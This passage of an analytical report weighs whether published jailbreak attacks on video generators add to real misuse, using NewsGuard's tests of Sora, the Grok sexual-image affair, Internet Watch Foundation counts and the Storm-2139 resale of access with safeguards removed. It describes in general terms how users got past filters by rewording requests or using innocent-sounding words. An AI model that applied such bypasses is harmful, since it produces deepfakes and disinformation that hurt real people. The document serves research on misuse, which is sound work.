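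Even then, AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions the Internet Watch Foundation as a candidate. AISI and the Home Office are to design the conditions with experts from industry, child protection, policing and universities. They want to keep the material from leaking and to protect the people who have to look at it. A short list serves both aims, but it means independent academics will probably have to rely on what the authorised testers decide to publish.

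Some campaigners think that permission isn't enough. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC said testing should be compulsory. The Act doesn't require a developer that never applies for authorisation to test its model. The institute says that tests before release can't prevent all later misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run and alter on their own computers.

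Parliament has separately created an offence aimed at those altered models. Once in force, it will carry up to five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child abuse imagery. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The planned testing defence would also cover this offence, so an authorised charity could lawfully examine such a tool.

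A US court decision has loosened the law in a way that hardly helps testers. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes the October 2026 ruling in *United States v. Anderegg*. A federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects a person's private possession of AI-generated abuse images at home, provided that the images depict no real person and never leave the house. Judge John Z. Lee, who wrote the ruling, invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the 1969 and 2002 decisions that led to it.

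A test of a deployed video generator would rarely meet these conditions. The company's computers make the video and send it to the tester, so it doesn't stay within a private home. A tester also can't be sure that a generated face resembles no real child, and documenting the result would mean showing it to somebody. Congress doesn't appear to have passed an equivalent of the British defence, and an exemption in state law wouldn't prevent a federal prosecution. American researchers who suspect that a video generator can produce this material can report it, but they have no safe way to confirm their suspicion first.

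## How people misuse video generators in practice

How much a published attack adds to misuse depends on what people can already do without it. Some people get a harmful video by asking for one. Others use products with weak filters, or open-weight models with none. Investigators have counted a lot of the resulting material, but much of it is still images, and the counts seldom show how people learned to make it.

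### Tests with ordinary requests

Two weeks after OpenAI released Sora 2, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested it (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). Two analysts took 20 false claims that had recently spread online and typed each into the app as a plain statement. They left out claims about named public officials because OpenAI's rules barred videos of public figures. When Sora refused a claim, they reworded it up to twice.

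Sora made a video for 11 of the 20 claims (55%) at the first attempt and for 16 (80%) after the analysts reworded the ones it refused. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with an anchor reading the falsehood, and they typically took less than five minutes to make. Sora produced videos for all five of the claims that came from Russian influence operations.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company bans misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and acts when it detects misuse. Felix also mentioned the moving watermark, the hidden metadata and internal tools that can trace a video back to Sora. Most of these measures help only after someone has made the video.

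With only 20 claims in the sample, the true rate after rewording could be anywhere between about 56% and 94%. Still, a published attack could have added at most four videos in this test, raising the total from 16 to 20. The attack papers lack a baseline in which a person rewords refused requests by hand. NewsGuard's test comes close to that baseline, although its false news claims are quite different from the requests in the researchers' benchmark.

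A published method could have made a much bigger difference for other harms. In OpenAI's tests, Sora 2's safeguards blocked 98.4% of sexual content that used a real person's likeness. An attack that worked on 60% of such requests would have raised the success rate by about 58 percentage points. Videos of public figures were also harder to obtain. NewsGuard tried and failed to get videos of Donald Trump and Elon Musk. A request for a video of Volodymyr Zelensky worked on 10 October 2025 but failed from several accounts on 15 and 16 October. OpenAI may have started blocking such requests in those five days, or the first result may have been luck.

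NewsGuard also found three Sora videos, made by other people, that had spread as supposed proof that police pepper-sprayed antifa protesters. They drew millions of views, and many viewers seemed to believe them even though the Sora watermark was still visible. In NewsGuard's own test, Sora refused to make a video of a similar claim about the National Guard, so a refusal to one tester is weak evidence that nobody else can get the video.

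NewsGuard used 20 more Sora videos of false claims in a later study, but that study tested whether chatbots could recognise them as AI-generated. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT failed 92.5% of the time. The Brennan Center repeated its disinformation tests in 2026, but only on still-image generators. The closest evidence for newer video products comes from the plain requests in the 2026 attack papers. Those requests covered many kinds of harm, so they don't show whether video generators have become better at refusing requests for false news.

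### The Grok affair

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI gave users of the social network X a button for editing pictures with Grok, including pictures that other people had posted. Within days, people were turning ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports this and finds that both companies broke Canada's privacy law because they lacked valid consent from the people shown.

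Several groups tried to measure how many sexualised images Grok had made. The New York Times (2026) made a deliberately cautious estimate of those showing women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, also included men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH examined 20,000 images with the help of AI, classed 12,995 as sexualised, and applied that share to all 4.6 million images that Grok had made. The Canadian report also cites AI Forensics, a non-profit group that counted people in minimal clothing.

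| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women, over nine days | At least 1.8 million (41% of posts) |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone, 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million (65%) |
| AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal clothing, 25 December to 1 January | More than half of a sample of over 20,000 |
| AI Forensics | The same, 13 and 14 January | Close to 10% of the sample |

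CCDH's sample was large enough that the sampling error on its 65% is less than one percentage point, so the gap between 41% and 65% must come mostly from different definitions and methods. Its estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026) writes "at least" 23,000 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, but 23,000 was CCDH's best estimate, not a minimum.

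All these counts are of images, although Grok also makes videos, and they don't show whether people needed a workaround. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs, or try to establish consent. X and xAI told the Canadian investigators that "adversarial users" had deliberately got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) said when announcing the findings that the image tool had lacked proper safeguards at launch.

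Both accounts could be true, since a weak filter is easy to bypass. A company looks less careless if it can blame determined attackers, and outsiders can't check that claim without its logs. But even by the companies' account, users needed little more than the right wording. They could also learn from each other, because people make requests to the @Grok account in public threads and its answers are public by default. Anyone who saw a request work could copy it without knowing about any academic paper.

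X limited the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and added technical blocks some days later. The fall in AI Forensics' figures, from more than half to about 10%, suggests that many of the people involved were casual users who gave up when the task became harder. Some may instead have moved to Grok's separate app and website, where others can see a result only if the user shares its link. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to count harmful images there. X could give only a count of the posts it had removed after reports from users in Canada, 126 by 6 March.

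Misuse continued after the January limits. *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, June 2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Some of these may have dated from before the limits. Clubic also reported that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. Few people needed such guides when Grok's restrictions were looser, so tightening them seems to have made workarounds more valuable.

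The affair also suggests that attack papers won't improve every product, since a company that hasn't built well-known protections has little to learn from a paper on how to defeat them. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In its three annual reports to the EU on the risks of its service, X never mentioned Grok, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Public outrage may do more than attack papers, since X restricted the feature within two weeks of the first reports.

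Regulators have been slower. The British regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation into X on 12 January, according to its *Freedom of Information request*, and was still publishing updates on the Grok case in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission announced another investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and Vergnolle reports that it was unfinished in early December. The Canadian commissioner accepted in June that the companies had added several layers of safeguards, but kept the complaint open because they had not shown that the safeguards worked.

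### Open-weight models and purpose-built services

People who make sexual abuse imagery of children often use tools that have no safety filters to bypass. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 3,443 AI videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, according to its summary *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. They placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

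bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) reports that the charity assessed 6,310 AI images in the first six months of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. That total covers images, so it doesn't show whether videos kept rising at the same rate.

These numbers depend partly on what the public reports and where analysts look, so the count can rise faster or slower than the amount of material. A 260-fold increase is still hard to explain by search habits alone. The IWF thinks new open-weight video models may have contributed, and its analysts say several released in 2025 became popular with offenders "instantly". But the charity doesn't record which model produced each video, so this link, which matters a great deal to the argument about substitutes, rests on experienced analysts' impressions rather than measurement.

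The analysts describe offenders with very different levels of skill. Some use powerful computers and complicated methods that can take months to master. They also adapt models to reproduce the likeness of a known victim, then share those models so that others can make new videos without doing the work themselves. Other offenders need little skill, because many websites can produce a sexual video of a person from a single photograph. Apps that once altered only still pictures now offer video too.

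Neither skilled nor unskilled offenders have much use for a jailbreak of a product with safety filters. The skilled ones have their own models, and the unskilled ones can use a service that does everything for them. Publishing an attack on Google's video generator would therefore probably add little to this kind of abuse, and fixing Google's filter would probably prevent little of it.

The IWF's evidence is less reassuring about written methods in general. When one skilled offender adapts a model and shares it, many others can use it. Offenders evidently share instructions too, since the IWF says the British government's measures cover the guidance they use as well as the tools. A proposed EU directive would also criminalise instructional material intended to facilitate child sexual abuse. Academic papers aren't written with that intent, but the way offenders share models and guidance shows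 how a technique that only a few people can understand might still reach many.

Sexual images of classmates, colleagues and former partners are harder to count, because nobody searches for them systematically and many victims never find out. Reports to Report Remove, a British helpline for children whose sexual images are online or might end up there, give one indication. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) says that hundreds of young people contacted the helpline about faked or manipulated pictures in the first half of 2026, and it had received more such reports by October than in all of 2025. The reports don't identify the tool used, and some of the pictures may come from ordinary editing software.

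The main attraction of a guarded product is its quality. This matters more to someone forging news footage, who needs to fool viewers. A free model may be good enough for someone who wants to humiliate a person.

### Stolen access and shared instructions

Some people have stolen access to AI products with safeguards in order to misuse them. In February 2025, Microsoft named several people it accused of belonging to a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, members of the network used customers' exposed login details to get into AI services, altered what the services could do, and resold the access with instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities. These are allegations in a civil case, and they concern images rather than video.

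The case suggests that jailbreaks can be valuable even when free substitutes exist. Buyers paid for a commercial image service with its safeguards removed, although open-weight image models were already available. They may have wanted better images, or lacked the hardware or skill to run a model themselves.

It also shows how a method can spread to people who couldn't understand it themselves. Buyers in such a scheme don't need to read research or devise a request, because the seller has done both. A paper with very few criminal readers could therefore produce many new misusers if one of those readers sold its method as a service. Researchers would underestimate that risk if they considered only whether a lone amateur could follow the mathematics.

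Most sharing is less organised. *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter on misinformation from RMIT, an Australian university, noted in November that Sora users were passing around prompts that got past its limits on sexual and other content. Like the guides to Grok, these came from users who experiment with a product and tell others what worked. Such users have some advantages over academics in sharing attacks because they can post a result within minutes and replace it when the developer blocks it.

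An older study suggests that most misuse has taken even less skill. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024) analysed about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and found that most people had used easily available features that required little technical expertise, instead of attacking the AI system itself.

That finding fits the Grok affair well, but it predates the wide availability of convincing AI video. It also depends on incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A journalist can often tell that a video is fake but not how its maker got it past a filter, and someone who misuses a generator carefully is less likely to be noticed. So the share of misuse that involves a workaround could be higher than the reported incidents suggest.

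### Whether misusers take up academic attacks

The counts of Grok images and abuse videos don't record where the people responsible learned their methods. The lack of examples of misusers taking attacks from academic papers is therefore little evidence that it doesn't happen.

Developers' records of who requested what are the best evidence of misuse, but developers rarely publish them. Even a developer would struggle to trace a method to its source, because people who misuse a generator don't say where they learned the method. A technique from a paper may pass through a forum post, a video tutorial and a paid tool, with somebody changing the wording each time, so it may end up looking nothing like the paper's examples.

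Resemblance to a published attack is also poor evidence of copying. The innocent-sounding wording that xAI described exploits a general weakness of filters that researchers have written about for years. Ordinary users can find it by trial and error, and some probably did. Two research groups published closely related attacks on video generators within four months of each other in 2026, and even specialists would have struggled to tell whether one had influenced the other.

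A search for harmful videos made with methods from papers would also need to be large. If investigators traced the methods behind 300 randomly chosen harmful videos and found that none came from a paper, the true share could still be as high as about 1%. In an episode the size of the Grok affair, 1% would be 30,000 images.

Lee and colleagues' attack on Sora 2 and other commercial products became public only in September 2025, and most of the other video attacks are more recent. Misusers may need time to notice such work and turn it into something easy to use, so a lack of known cases in late 2026 is weaker evidence than it would be after ten years.

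### Easy substitutes today and tighter products later

Evidence of actual misuse suggests that publishing attacks currently adds little to the problem. Video generators often accept prompts for false news claims without any workaround, products with weak safeguards have produced millions of sexual images, and people who make child abuse imagery have models they can run at home. People with these options have little reason to study a research paper.

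That view depends on the easy routes staying open. X restricted Grok, and guides to its restrictions were circulating within months. The EU's ban on tools that generate nude images of people took effect in early December 2026, and Britain has created an offence aimed at models adapted for child abuse imagery. If such measures make the easy routes harder to find, more people will turn to guarded products, and a working method for defeating the filters will be more useful to them. It will be most useful if the companies with the best models keep them closed, so that no free model can produce an equally convincing video.

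The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) saw AI-generated child sexual abuse videos develop within a year from simple clips into films with several characters, different locations and sound. If open-weight models keep improving at that pace, a guarded product may offer misusers little extra, however strict its filters are. Banning open-weight models would not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

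How much a published method helps someone misuse a video generator will also depend on the harm. It could help a lot with fake clips of politicians, a subject companies guard more closely than most, but add almost nothing for someone making crude gore.

Better data could show which of these situations applies. Developers could take a random sample of the harmful videos they detect and publish what share came from plain requests, simple rewordings or known attacks. If nearly all came from plain requests, publishing attacks matters little for that product. If the share from known attacks grew after the developer tightened its filters, that would suggest publishing attacks does matter. The sample would miss harmful videos that the developer never detected, which are more likely to involve clever methods, so developers should also include videos found by outsiders.

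The police and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) see material from many tools. When the police seize an offender's computer, they could record which model made the videos, whether the offender had adapted it, and whether there were saved instructions. Even a few hundred such records would help measure how offenders make these videos, which analysts now judge by impression.

Researchers could learn more by studying what happens when a company changes its rules. When X restricted Grok in January, its users could stop, find a workaround or move to another tool. Counts from rival products and purpose-built websites over the same weeks would have shown how many moved. If most stopped, ease of use matters greatly, and publishing a method that restores it could do real harm. If most moved within days, neither the restriction nor a paper on how to defeat it would change the total amount of misuse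 very much.

Outside testers could repeat NewsGuard's experiment without access to logs. Every few months, they could send the same false claims to several video generators, reword refused requests a fixed number of times, and record how convincing the videos are. They should also send the claims to the best open-weight model. A published attack would add the most to what misusers can already do where the commercial products refuse nearly everything and the open-weight model's videos convince nobody.
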